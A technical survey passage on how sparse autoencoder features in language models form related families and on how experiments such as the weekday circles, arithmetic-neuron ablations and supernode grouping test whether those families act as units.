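*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* attributes the similar directions of related features to correlations between them. Suppose two features always occur together, each with a value of 1, and the network gives both the same direction, with a length of 1/√2. The output for each feature is then ½ from its own value plus ½ from the other's, which gives the correct value of 1. The squared lengths add up to 1, whereas those of two perpendicular directions of length 1 would add up to 2. If only one feature occurs, the network wrongly returns ½ for both, so sharing a direction is worthwhile only when this is rare.

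The same reduction in squared weight is possible for large sets of features. If d features vary in only m independent ways, a network can rebuild them all with a total squared weight of m, whereas keeping them apart and filtering out the interference takes a total of about d. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights used to train many models, favours the solution with the smaller total.

To test this on real text, the researchers recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each of 1.6 million passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained a network to compress and rebuild these lists. The true features are known here, because they are the words themselves.

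In a network with 200 dimensions, a map of the word directions showed separate clusters for categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. Compressing correlated words is therefore enough to produce clusters and circles, since these networks don't predict text and have no later layers that could use a cluster.

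The overlap also improved the network's output. The network could barely rebuild "Beatles" when that was the only word present, but in 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the result. When similar words occurred without "Beatles", the negative constant bᵢ helped prevent a false positive.

But correlated features don't always point in similar directions. In one experiment, researchers trained networks on 12 artificial features with circular correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, they were all perpendicular. The correlations were the same each time, so the lack of a directional cluster is weak evidence that features are unrelated.

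Similar directions can also arise without correlations. In another experiment, a small network learned to predict the direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities occurred only once, so no two cities were associated in the data. The network still represented their map coordinates. A linear probe explained 98% of the variance (R²) in the coordinates of cities it hadn't been trained on. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the part of the vectors that encodes the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed that part.

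Nearby cities therefore had similar coordinates in the network because the network used those coordinates to calculate the answer. Checking for co-occurrence can distinguish this cause from correlation in a controlled experiment, but not for the months, which are correlated in text and which a language model may also use in calculations.

The SAE adds its own influence on directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two features as

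(dᵢ·dⱼ) × average of fᵢ(x)fⱼ(x)

If the Monday and Tuesday features have a cosine of 0.8 but never fire on the same token, their effective interference is zero. Features that do fire together are different. Take a simple SAE that uses the same unit vectors for its encoder and decoder and has no constants. If x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, the encoder computes the first strength as

d₁·x = f₁ + (d₁·d₂)f₂

which is correct only if the directions are perpendicular. Training therefore pushes features that fire together apart and leaves alternatives free to overlap. An SAE with constants or separate encoder directions can correct for the overlap in other ways. In experiments on Pythia-160M, the more constrained SAEs reduced overlap mainly between features that fire together.

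The Wikipedia experiment doesn't contradict this, because its words appeared in the same passage, not in the same token. Clusters of SAE directions should therefore contain many alternatives, such as different weekdays, and relatively few features that describe different aspects of one word. Li and colleagues found that the similarity between features' directions partly matches how often they fire in the same 256-token block, which is compatible with both results.

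### One object cut into pieces

A family could also be a single continuous object that the dictionary has split into separate features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah points out that neighbouring points on such an object are nearly parallel by definition, so features covering neighbouring parts will be too. He suggests looking at intermediate cases. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for one continuous object rather than seven separate features.

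Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, develop this idea into a model of activations. In their model, an activation is a sum of points, one from each of the few manifolds that apply to the current text. A manifold here is a line or surface, which may be curved, such as a circle of weekdays or a line of temperatures. An ordinary feature, which has one direction and a strength, is the special case where the manifold is a straight line.

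A dictionary can represent a manifold in three ways, each with its own pattern of firing:

| Name | How features cover the manifold | Which features fire together |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A few features span all of it | The same few at every point |
| Shattering | Each feature covers a separate region | Almost none |
| Dilution | Many redundant features overlap | Some pairs do, others exclude each other |

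In the first case, the features may be nearly perpendicular, so cosine similarity can miss the family. In the second, immediate neighbours may be close in direction, but the features never fire together, so ordinary co-activation misses the family.

### A test with known groups

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues tested a different grouping method on artificial data. They made 48 manifolds, six each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. They placed these at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds, with very little noise. They then trained SAEs with 512 features, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once.

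To group the features, they marked each one as on (+1) or off (−1) for every data point and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here, sᵢ is the state of feature i and hᵢ accounts for how often it fires. Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j after accounting for all the others. It is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The researchers grouped the features using Louvain community detection, which Leiden is based on, and ignored the signs of the links, so two features that never fire together can still belong to the same group.

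The method worked well when the SAE allowed roughly 8 to 16 active features. The links then formed clean blocks that matched the true manifolds, and the recovered groups reproduced the original shapes. With fewer, different manifolds shared features and the blocks were weak. The features for one manifold split into several blocks when the SAE allowed more. Representing four manifolds of two or three dimensions each takes about ten active features, which may be why this range worked best.

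Matching blocks show that the method can recover the groups, but the right sparsity is unknown for a language model. In the artificial data, the four manifolds in each point were chosen at random, so unrelated manifolds had no tendency to occur together. Real text adds a major difficulty, because days and bus routes do occur together there, and an Ising link between their features could reflect the subject of the text instead of a common manifold.

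Mutual exclusion is also harder to observe directly when features are rare. Each artificial manifold was active in one data point out of twelve. If two language features each fire on one token in 10,000, they would coincide by chance only once in 100 million tokens, so never seeing them together in a smaller sample wouldn't show that they exclude each other.

Without using labels, the method still recovered plausible groups in Llama-3.1-8B for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found that SAEs at the model's layer 19 were in the dilution regime, with each manifold spread over more features than its dimension requires. Many SAEs had some features that fired on calendar years with the same final digit and others that fired on years in the same decade. A family of year features could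 thus link 1987 with 1997 as well as with 1988.

They also compared five similarity measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising links and conditional co-activation separated the three subjects clearly, but decoder cosine did not. This small test shows that decoder directions can fail to reveal a family of related features, but it doesn't show that they usually do. Engels and colleagues did find the GPT-2 weekdays from decoder directions.

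Their comparison of SAE designs offers evidence on whether a family of features can persist when its individual features change. Decoder directions from different SAEs matched poorly, but the SAEs agreed closely when compared only on their features' activity at points on one manifold. This fits the idea that different dictionaries divide the same object in different ways. However, the object is partly a result of the prompts. The temperature prompts all had the form "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with a different number, and a smooth curve is easier to find when nothing else changes.

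If the unit is really a manifold, a dictionary could learn it as one. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do this by giving each unit a block of directions instead of a single one. Their starting point is to minimise

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × number of active blocks

The penalty depends only on the number of active blocks, so a position within a block can use all the block's directions without increasing it. Rotating the directions within a block doesn't change the penalty either. The penalty therefore doesn't favour splitting a circle into separate weekday features.

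On artificial manifolds similar to those above, the best-matching block recovered each manifold with an R² between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the highest possible value of 0.99. An ordinary SAE scored about 0.53. The test favours blocks because it measures how well a single unit recovers each manifold, and because the data have exactly the structure that the block method assumes. The ordinary SAE's low score therefore means that it spread the information over several features, not that it lost it.

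### Features built from smaller parts

Features could also be similar because they share parts. If a Monday feature were an equal mixture of "weekday" and "Monday", and a Tuesday feature an equal mixture of "weekday" and "Tuesday", their cosine similarity would be 0.5, assuming the parts are perpendicular.

Absorption produces mixtures of this kind. In Chanin and colleagues' calculation, a fully absorbed "short" feature points along the sum of "short" and "starts with S". A similar feature for "snake" would have a cosine of 0.5 with it. In practice, the effect can be much smaller. The real "short" feature they found overlapped only slightly with the "starts with S" direction. Two features with that little overlap would have a cosine of about 0.01 from the shared part, too little to form a cluster.

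*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* examines whether a dictionary can find the smallest parts, or "atoms". It assumes that every activation is a weighted sum of at most K atoms, and that no small set of atoms is close to redundant. Specifically, for any weights v on up to 2K atoms, the weighted sum must have length at least γ‖v‖, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. For the difference between two atoms, this means their cosine similarity can't exceed 1 − γ². The theory allows related atoms to point in similar directions but doesn't explain why they would.

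Under these assumptions, the atoms are the most efficient exact description. A dictionary with fewer features than there are atoms must sometimes use at least twice as many features as the atomic dictionary to describe a single input. For example, a dictionary might save space by using a single feature for a tree beside a pavement. It would then need that feature plus one for "no pavement" to describe a tree in a field.

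The theory predicts that wider dictionaries, with a suitable number of active features, will keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. A general feature that disappears when it splits should return in a wider dictionary. A test on two text-embedding models used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every wider one. Between 26% and 59% were shared by dictionaries trained on different text, compared with at most 15% of the directions found by principal component analysis, which finds those of greatest variation.

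They also tested three hierarchies: word prefixes, geography and biological species. The dictionaries represented each level best at one of the two largest widths. Some general features became harder to find at middle widths but returned at larger ones. This is good evidence that some splitting is temporary, and that a prefix family can include both a general feature and its specific cases.

These figures suggest more stability than Paulo and Belrose found when they changed only the random seed. The models and matching rules differ, so the two results don't directly conflict. The embeddings are also final outputs, not activations that later layers process.

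A comment on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* points out that infinitely many pairs of perpendicular directions can describe the same plane, and an SAE's training data don't label the pair the researchers had in mind. The atomic theory avoids this ambiguity by assuming that every combination of K atoms occurs, with enough variation in their strengths. Text doesn't satisfy this assumption exactly, because a single token can't be both "Monday" and "Tuesday". The proof that the set of atoms is unique therefore doesn't cover weekday features as it stands. The theory has a separate result for features that fire only when a more general feature does.

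### What clustering by direction finds

The three accounts lead to different predictions about which features will be close and how a wider dictionary will change them. The table lists these predictions, not experimental results.

| Source of the closeness | Which features should be close | Effect of a wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations in the data | Those that occur in similar contexts | Little change, since the overlap is already in the activations |
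| A divided manifold | Neighbours, in a meaningful order | More pieces, with closer neighbours |
| Shared parts | Those with a part in common | Less overlap, as the parts get their own features |

When seven features are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and with 14 features this rises to 0.90. Measuring the same family of features in several dictionaries could therefore distinguish between the last two explanations, provided each dictionary has a suitable number of active features.

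Researchers have clustered the decoder directions of GPT2-Small and Gemma-2-2b using HDBSCAN, a density-based method that can leave some features unclustered. One cluster at layer 0 of GPT2-Small had 17 features, all for compass directions such as "northern" and "southern". At layer 5, another contained features for the days of the week, which formed a circle when plotted. A third had five features for different uses of the word "side".

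The "side" cluster is easiest to explain by a shared part, the word itself, because its meanings belong in different contexts. The weekday circle is consistent with either a manifold or correlations in the text. The weekday cluster also contained a feature for "yesterday", which has no place in the cycle but shares a grammatical role with the weekdays, so more than one explanation may apply to the same cluster.

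These examples cover a small part of the dictionaries. HDBSCAN left more than 90% of features unclustered at every layer of Gemma-2-2b. In GPT2-Small, it clustered about 35% of features at the best layer, and some settings left more than 90% unclustered at the last layer. Because HDBSCAN treated most features as noise, these results can't support the claim that features in general form clusters that point in similar directions.

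Crowding alone could explain the difference between the models. The GPT2-Small dictionaries have 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, whereas the Gemma dictionaries have about 7. More features per dimension leave less room between them and may also mean more splitting. The unclustered features could still belong to families whose members are perpendicular or only moderately close.

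Features can cluster by activation pattern without pointing in similar directions, as a study of a chess model found. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a neural network with a search over possible moves. He trained SAEs on pairs of positions, one from a strong line of play and one from a weaker line. He then grouped the features by their activation patterns and found clusters, although many features were outliers. In the two clusters he examined, decoder directions were no more similar within a cluster than between clusters.

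One would expect this if an SAE pushes apart features that fire together. The dictionary was also fairly poor, which limits the evidence. A classifier using all the dictionary's features to tell strong lines from weaker ones had an F1 score of only 0.58, and 153 features fired less than 0.1% of the time.

In image models, features in the same family may point in different directions for another reason. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, studied InceptionV1, an older image classifier in which researchers had already identified families such as curve detectors. A detector for curves that open upwards and one for curves that open to the left do the same job at different angles, but their directions don't have to be close.

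Gorton trained a dictionary to predict how the network would respond to 32 rotated and reflected versions of each image. Each feature's decoder vector therefore has 32 blocks, one per version. To compare two features, she rearranged one vector's blocks to match each rotation or reflection and kept the highest cosine similarity. The resulting map separated the known families clearly, while a map of an ordinary SAE blurred the borders between them.

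The comparison changes both the dictionary and the similarity measure, because the ordinary SAE's map used plain cosine similarity. Taking the best match over all rotations makes rotated copies of a feature similar by definition, so much of the improvement could come from the measure rather than the dictionary. The two UMAP plots were also compared only by eye. But the blocks do show how a feature behaves under rotation. A line detector's pattern repeats after half a turn, while a curve detector's repeats only after a full turn.

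Fel and colleagues analysed the same network using blocks of directions and found that its curve-detecting neurons all read from one continuous curve manifold. The separate detectors would then be samples of that manifold at different angles, and counting them would be a poor way to estimate how many things the network represents.

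## Interventions: whether a group acts as a unit in the model

Features can fire together, point in similar directions and have similar explanations without the model using them together. An intervention tests more directly whether the model uses them as a unit. Researchers change what a group contributes to the activations, let the later layers run as usual and measure the effect on the output. If the group is a unit, the output should change as expected from its supposed role, and change more than when researchers do the same to a random group of equal size and activity.

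The experiment needs a random group for comparison because almost any large change damages a model's output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing ten date features lowers accuracy on calendar questions by 30 percentage points. If removing ten other randomly chosen features that fire just as strongly lowers it by 28 points, the experiment provides little evidence that the date features act as a unit.

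The choice of intervention also depends on whether the group's features fire together. On the word "Monday", only one of the seven weekday features may fire, and removing all seven then has the same effect as removing that one. A better test replaces Monday's contribution with Tuesday's and checks whether the answer moves by one day. Removing the whole group is more informative when its features fire together, because one can make up for the loss of another.

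### Clusters that don't reduce to single directions

Engels and colleagues clustered decoder directions and found circles in GPT-2 for weekdays, months, and twentieth-century years, and circles in Mistral 7B for weekdays and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first component measured how strongly the features fired.

A two-dimensional plot can always combine two unrelated features, so they needed a test for whether a group really has more than one dimension. They call a group reducible if some rotation and shift of its space splits it into parts a and b that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first case, and breeds of dog an example of the second. Real activations rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so the test measures how close they come:

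S = minimum over rotations of I(a; b)

M = maximum over v and c of P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²])

Here, f is a point in the plane, I is mutual information and ε is 0.1. S is high if no rotation makes the two coordinates independent. M is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line, and it is high if one coordinate is often close to zero. A circle has a high S because its coordinates depend on each other however it is rotated, and a low M because no narrow straight band covers much of it.

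Among 1,000 GPT-2 clusters ranked by (1 − M) × S, the weekday cluster came 9th, the year cluster 15th and the month cluster 28th. When the two scores were combined differently, the month cluster fell to 105th while the other two stayed near the top. Engels and colleagues had picked out these clusters by eye beforehand, and they could not explain why they found so few other interpretable ones. The scores are purely statistical, so a group could do well on both without affecting anything the model does.

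### Changing the day in a calendar question

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". GPT-2, which had the clearest clusters, could solve hardly any of them, so the researchers intervened on other models.

| Model | Circles found by clustering | Weekday problems solved | Month problems solved | Plane used for interventions |
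|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Weekdays, months, years | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 | None |
| Mistral 7B | Weekdays, months | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 | Fitted to labelled prompts; for weekdays, also the cluster's own plane |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 | Fitted to labelled prompts |

Most of the experiments therefore didn't use a cluster. Engels and colleagues reduced the activations for the starting day to five principal components and trained a linear probe to place day number α at the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). They then moved the activation to another day's point and set everything outside the probe's plane to its average over all the prompts. They measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the answer the new day requires, so a negative number means the model scored the new answer higher.

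In early layers, changing only these two dimensions had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The two dimensions were nearly enough to determine which day the later layers used. When Engels and colleagues moved the activation to other points in the plane, including points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

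The circle also usually outperformed a baseline that replaced all five principal components. But the circle experiment averaged out the rest of the activation, while this baseline left it unchanged, including any remaining information about the original day. The main text doesn't compare the circle with a random plane either, though that would be an easy control to beat, since a random plane would contain little information about weekdays. A harder control would make a change of the same length along other directions that also distinguish the days.

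Engels and colleagues tested a cluster directly at layer 8 of Mistral 7B by intervening in the plane of the weekday cluster itself. The outcome was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the plane fitted to labelled prompts. These figures correspond to making the new answer about 7 and 13 times as likely as the old one. At layer 6, the cluster's plane still gave −2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect (0.029). The cluster's plane therefore carried over between layers better than the plane fitted for the task. This is good evidence that the model uses the information in the cluster, though it covers one cluster in one model, and the researchers still needed labelled prompts to find where each day lay in the plane.

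### Storing the day and doing the sum

Changing the starting day changes the answer both if the model calculates by moving around the circle and if it only reads the day from the circle and calculates elsewhere. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these possibilities in Llama-3.1-8B, a later model than the one Engels and colleagues used. Llama-3.1-8B also has the calendar circles, but for "six months after August", it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

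Feucht and colleagues copied part of an activation from one prompt to another. For each kind of problem, they trained a method to find the few dimensions at the last token that carry the result. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied in the other direction, the model completed an ordinary sum with 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and never with the name of a month. The model distinguished 3 from 15 at this stage, even though both correspond to March. A calculation that simply moved around a 12-month circle would have lost that difference.

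The timing is also evidence against the model using the circle to add. The result was present at the last token after layer 18, but a probe couldn't reliably find a circle of answers there until layers 22 to 25. So Engels and colleagues' claim that circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks seems too strong for Llama-3.1-8B, at least for the addition. Their interventions fit the more modest claim that the circle carries the day or month mentioned in the question to later layers. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B, so Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B might calculate differently.

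The same study gives an unusually clear example of a group that acts together, although its members are neurons rather than dictionary features. Feucht and colleagues selected the 28 neurons in layer 18's feed-forward block that write most directly to the dimensions carrying the result of an addition. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting the rest of the block to zero, more than 99% of its neurons, lowered accuracy only to 86%. A random set of 28 is therefore very unlikely to lower accuracy as much as the selected set did.

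The 28 neurons also divide into clusters with different roles. Some fire in a pattern that repeats every 2 numbers, others every 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each cluster writes to directions with the same period. The period-2 cluster consists of two neurons that track whether the result is odd or even. Removing these two moved probability from the correct answer to its immediate neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This is stronger evidence for the cluster's proposed role than a general drop in accuracy would be, because that role predicts this particular mistake.

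### A control with the same length of change

Gupta and colleagues used a control that would suit many tests of feature groups. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on Mistral's weekday circle, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. If positions between the days represent the time of day, moving an activation along the circle should change the hour a model predicts after "The train leaves on Wednesday at around".

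In Llama-3.1-8B, moving up to halfway to the next day on the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). A random change of the same length, perpendicular to the circle, had a similarly small effect. But a change of that length along the part of the difference between "late" and "early" that lies outside the circle moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on its sign. A change of this size can therefore affect the predicted hour on these prompts, so the tiny effect of moving on the circle can't be explained by the change being too small.

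The shifts that Engels and colleagues observed were real but small. In the later study, clock times moved the activation by at most about 6 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. An interpretable movement within a group can therefore be a side effect of the wording, and later layers may not use it as its position suggests.

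### Steering co-occurring features together

The weekday experiments cover only one well-known family. To test clusters more generally, researchers can compare steering features from the same cluster with steering unrelated features. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Parsons and colleagues that tested whether pairs of features with correlated attribution scores act differently from random pairs when steered together. An attribution score estimates how much a feature contributes to one answer over another. It is roughly the feature's strength multiplied by how much the difference between the two answers' scores would change if the model's activations moved slightly in the feature's direction.

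This exploratory experiment used GPT-2 Small and prompts about which sport an athlete plays. It pushed the activations against up to four features, taken either from the same cluster or from different clusters. Both reduced the probability of the correct sport by about the same amount, so the clusters showed no sign of acting as units.

The result is weak evidence against functional groups in general. All the features came from the same narrow task and had nonzero attribution scores on every prompt, so even features in different clusters had closely related functions. Other features might have compensated for a suppressed cluster. Subtracting a large multiple of several directions can also push the activation into a region where subtracting any set of features does similar damage. Comparing separate tasks would be more informative, for example by testing whether suppressing a sports cluster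 affects answers to sports questions more than answers to questions about capital cities.

### Supernodes chosen by people

Groups are also used to simplify diagrams of how features influence one another. A feature circuit is a graph whose nodes are features at different layers and whose links estimate the effect of one feature on another for a given prompt. Such a graph can contain hundreds of nodes. In Anthropic's 2025 work on attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues made the graphs readable by manually grouping features with similar meanings into "supernodes".

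For example, a graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" might have one supernode for Texas and another for Austin, the answer. If we replace the Texas group's contribution with that of a California group, the answer should become Sacramento. A successful swap would show that the chosen features carry the identity of the state in a form that later layers can use.

A successful intervention on a hand-picked group of features wouldn't show that the person had chosen the right members. A group of eight features might work because of two of them, and a ninth feature with an unclear explanation might matter more than any of the eight. People also tend to choose features whose explanations fit what they expect. When a person selects the members, there is no fixed procedure to repeat on random data, and another person might choose different members. Choosing the group before the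 intervention, then testing it on prompts that played no part in the choice, would leave less room to pick members that give the expected result.

### Supernodes chosen automatically

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, replace the manual choice with a measure of distance. Features at different layers have decoder directions in different activation spaces, so comparing the directions can be misleading. The method instead represents each feature by the tokens that activate it most strongly, and each token by its activations at all layers, joined into one long vector. The distance between features i and j is

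D(i, j) = minimum of Σ πₚ_q c(zₚ, z_q)

Here, zₚ and z_q are the vectors for tokens that activate i and j, c is the distance between them, and πₚ_q is the amount of weight moved from one to the other. Stronger activations have more weight. The calculation is like finding the least work needed to move one pile of earth into the shape of another. Two features are close if they fire in similar contexts, even if they never fire on the same token. The method then groups features into supernodes so that the average distance between members is small.

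Cao and colleagues tested the groups by giving a language model half the features in a supernode and asking it to describe what they had in common. The model then used that description to pick out the remaining members from a mixture that included features from other supernodes. Over 200 circuits, with 200 features compressed into 20 supernodes, accuracy was 64% for Gemma-2-2B and 74% for GPT-2 Small, compared with 62% and 72% for the best competing methods. With 50 features and five supernodes, the new method was the most accurate on Gemma but tied on GPT-2 with a method based on decoder directions.

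These scores measure whether a language model can recognise a common theme, so they share the weaknesses of explanation clusters. They don't show whether the compressed circuit keeps its behaviour, and the main text reports no test of this. Researchers could test it by replacing the individual strengths of each supernode's members with values calculated from a single number for the whole group, so that the members can't vary separately, and comparing the model's answers with the original ones. If the answers stayed the same, the supernodes would have kept the distinctions the model needs. If the answers changed, the compressed diagram would be a summary for readers and not a smaller version of the mechanism.

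Cao and colleagues tested single features behaviourally by replacing features at one layer with their closest matches from another. Their results show that such a test can be insensitive to the quality of the matches. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model judged 59% of their matches to be similar in meaning, compared with 17% for a method based on the distance between decoder vectors. Yet Gemma's prediction loss was 2.7478 with both sets of replacements. Each comparison involved only 100 sampled pairs, and most ordinary text may depend little on so few features. Good overall performance after compressing a circuit would therefore not be enough to show that its groups act as units. The test should use prompts on which the circuit matters, and a random grouping should fail it.

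Cao and colleagues got a more promising result by applying the method to many circuits and looking for features that repeatedly ended up in the same supernode. In circuits that continue numbered sequences, they found one group that detects an opening bracket and another that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Because these groups recur, they are less likely to be accidents of a single prompt. An intervention could now test them separately, since removing one should cause different errors from removing the other.

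### Clusters that predict what training will change

Clusters can be useful without being units of the model. Bhalla and colleagues used their 814 co-activation clusters to examine Dolci, a public preference dataset, because they wanted to know before training a model what it would learn from these preferences. For each cluster, they counted the features that fired in the chosen response but not the rejected one, subtracted the number that fired only in the rejected one, and divided by the size of the cluster.

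They then looked for kinds of data in which this difference was unusually large. To avoid circularity, they sorted the examples by the features active in the two responses combined, ignoring which response people had preferred. They also split the data in half and kept only effects with the same sign in both halves. This is a mild filter, because pure noise would pass it half the time.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to favour the chosen responses and compared its answers before and after. The predicted changes in the clusters explained 90% of the variance in the observed changes (R² = 0.9), but predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58). Many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, so the training may have had little effect on them.

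The clusters also helped identify specific problems in the data. Some chosen responses complied with unsafe requests, and the model's safety score fell after training. The model became more likely to accept the premise of speculative physics questions and to add links to answers on sensitive topics. A developer could use such a warning even if the clusters were only convenient summaries.

The R² could be high even if the clusters aren't units. Training makes the model's responses more like the chosen ones, so a feature that is more common in those responses will tend to become more common in the model's output. If this holds for individual features, it will also hold for the average of almost any set of them. Repeating the prediction with random sets of features, matched to the clusters in size and frequency, would show how much the clustering adds.

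The study also changed the training itself, but its controlled test didn't use the clusters. Bhalla and colleagues taught the model five traits, such as formality, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins, by altering 5% of the training data. They then tried to prevent the model from learning them. In one method, they replaced the reward r for a response with

r′ = r − λs

where s measures how strongly the response shows the trait and λ sets the size of the correction. This and two of the three other methods generally reduced the traits substantially. Removing individual tokens from training was less reliable for broad traits.

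The measure of a trait was a single direction, calculated from labelled examples as the difference between the average activations for responses with and without the trait. The result shows that information inside a model can help control what it learns, but not that co-activation clusters are the right units for doing so. A direct test would calculate the score s from a cluster, train the model with the corrected reward and compare the outcome with that of random groups whose scores have the same average and spread. O'Neill and colleagues' steering of whole families was also useful, but it was not such a test.

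### Designing a convincing test

None of these experiments combines all the controls the question requires. A test could start by clustering one dictionary, choosing a family and writing down its predicted effect before any intervention. For a weekday family, replacing Monday with Tuesday should shift the answers to calendar questions by one day and leave answers about capital cities unchanged.

The researchers would then repeat the intervention with perhaps 999 random groups. Each should have the same number of features as the real family, with similar firing rates and strengths, and its features should be active on the test prompts. If they weren't, removing them would do nothing and the real family would win too easily. The probability of a result at least this large under random grouping is approximately

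p = (1 + number of random groups with at least as large an effect) / 1,000

A random group matched for size and activity isn't a sufficient control when the cluster was formed by grouping features with similar directions. Ten perpendicular features of strength 1 add up to a vector of length √10, or about 3.2. If every pair has a cosine of 0.5, the length is √55, or about 7.4. Removing such a cluster would change the activation more than twice as much as removing a random group of perpendicular features, whether or not the model treats the cluster as a unit. Researchers should therefore rescale the changes to the same length, as Gupta and colleagues did, and report the results with and without rescaling.

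For features that fire together, it also helps to compare the joint effect with the separate ones:

interaction = effect of removing the group − sum of the effects of removing each feature alone

A large positive value could mean that the features back one another up, so that the model fails only when all of them are missing. The value is informative only if it is clearly larger than in the matched random groups, because a model's output doesn't respond in proportion to the size of a change, and this can produce an interaction in any group.

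The prompts for the final test should come from text not used for clustering or for choosing the strength of the intervention. Templates such as "Two days from Monday is" vary too little. In natural text, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same weekday were spread over a distance of about 0.65 times the circle's radius. Most of this spread came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After they removed the common shift, the spread fell to 0.23. Adding the difference between Tuesday and Monday to each activation preserves this context, which would be erased by moving every activation to a fixed "Tuesday" point. It also preserves whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

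Finally, the researchers should train a new dictionary from a different random seed, find the corresponding family without looking at its effects, and repeat the whole test. Many features don't recur across seeds, so the new family may have different members or a different number of them. If the model has a weekday unit, the two families should still cover much the same part of activation space and change the answers in the same way. If only the original family works, its success depends on how one dictionary happened to divide the activations.
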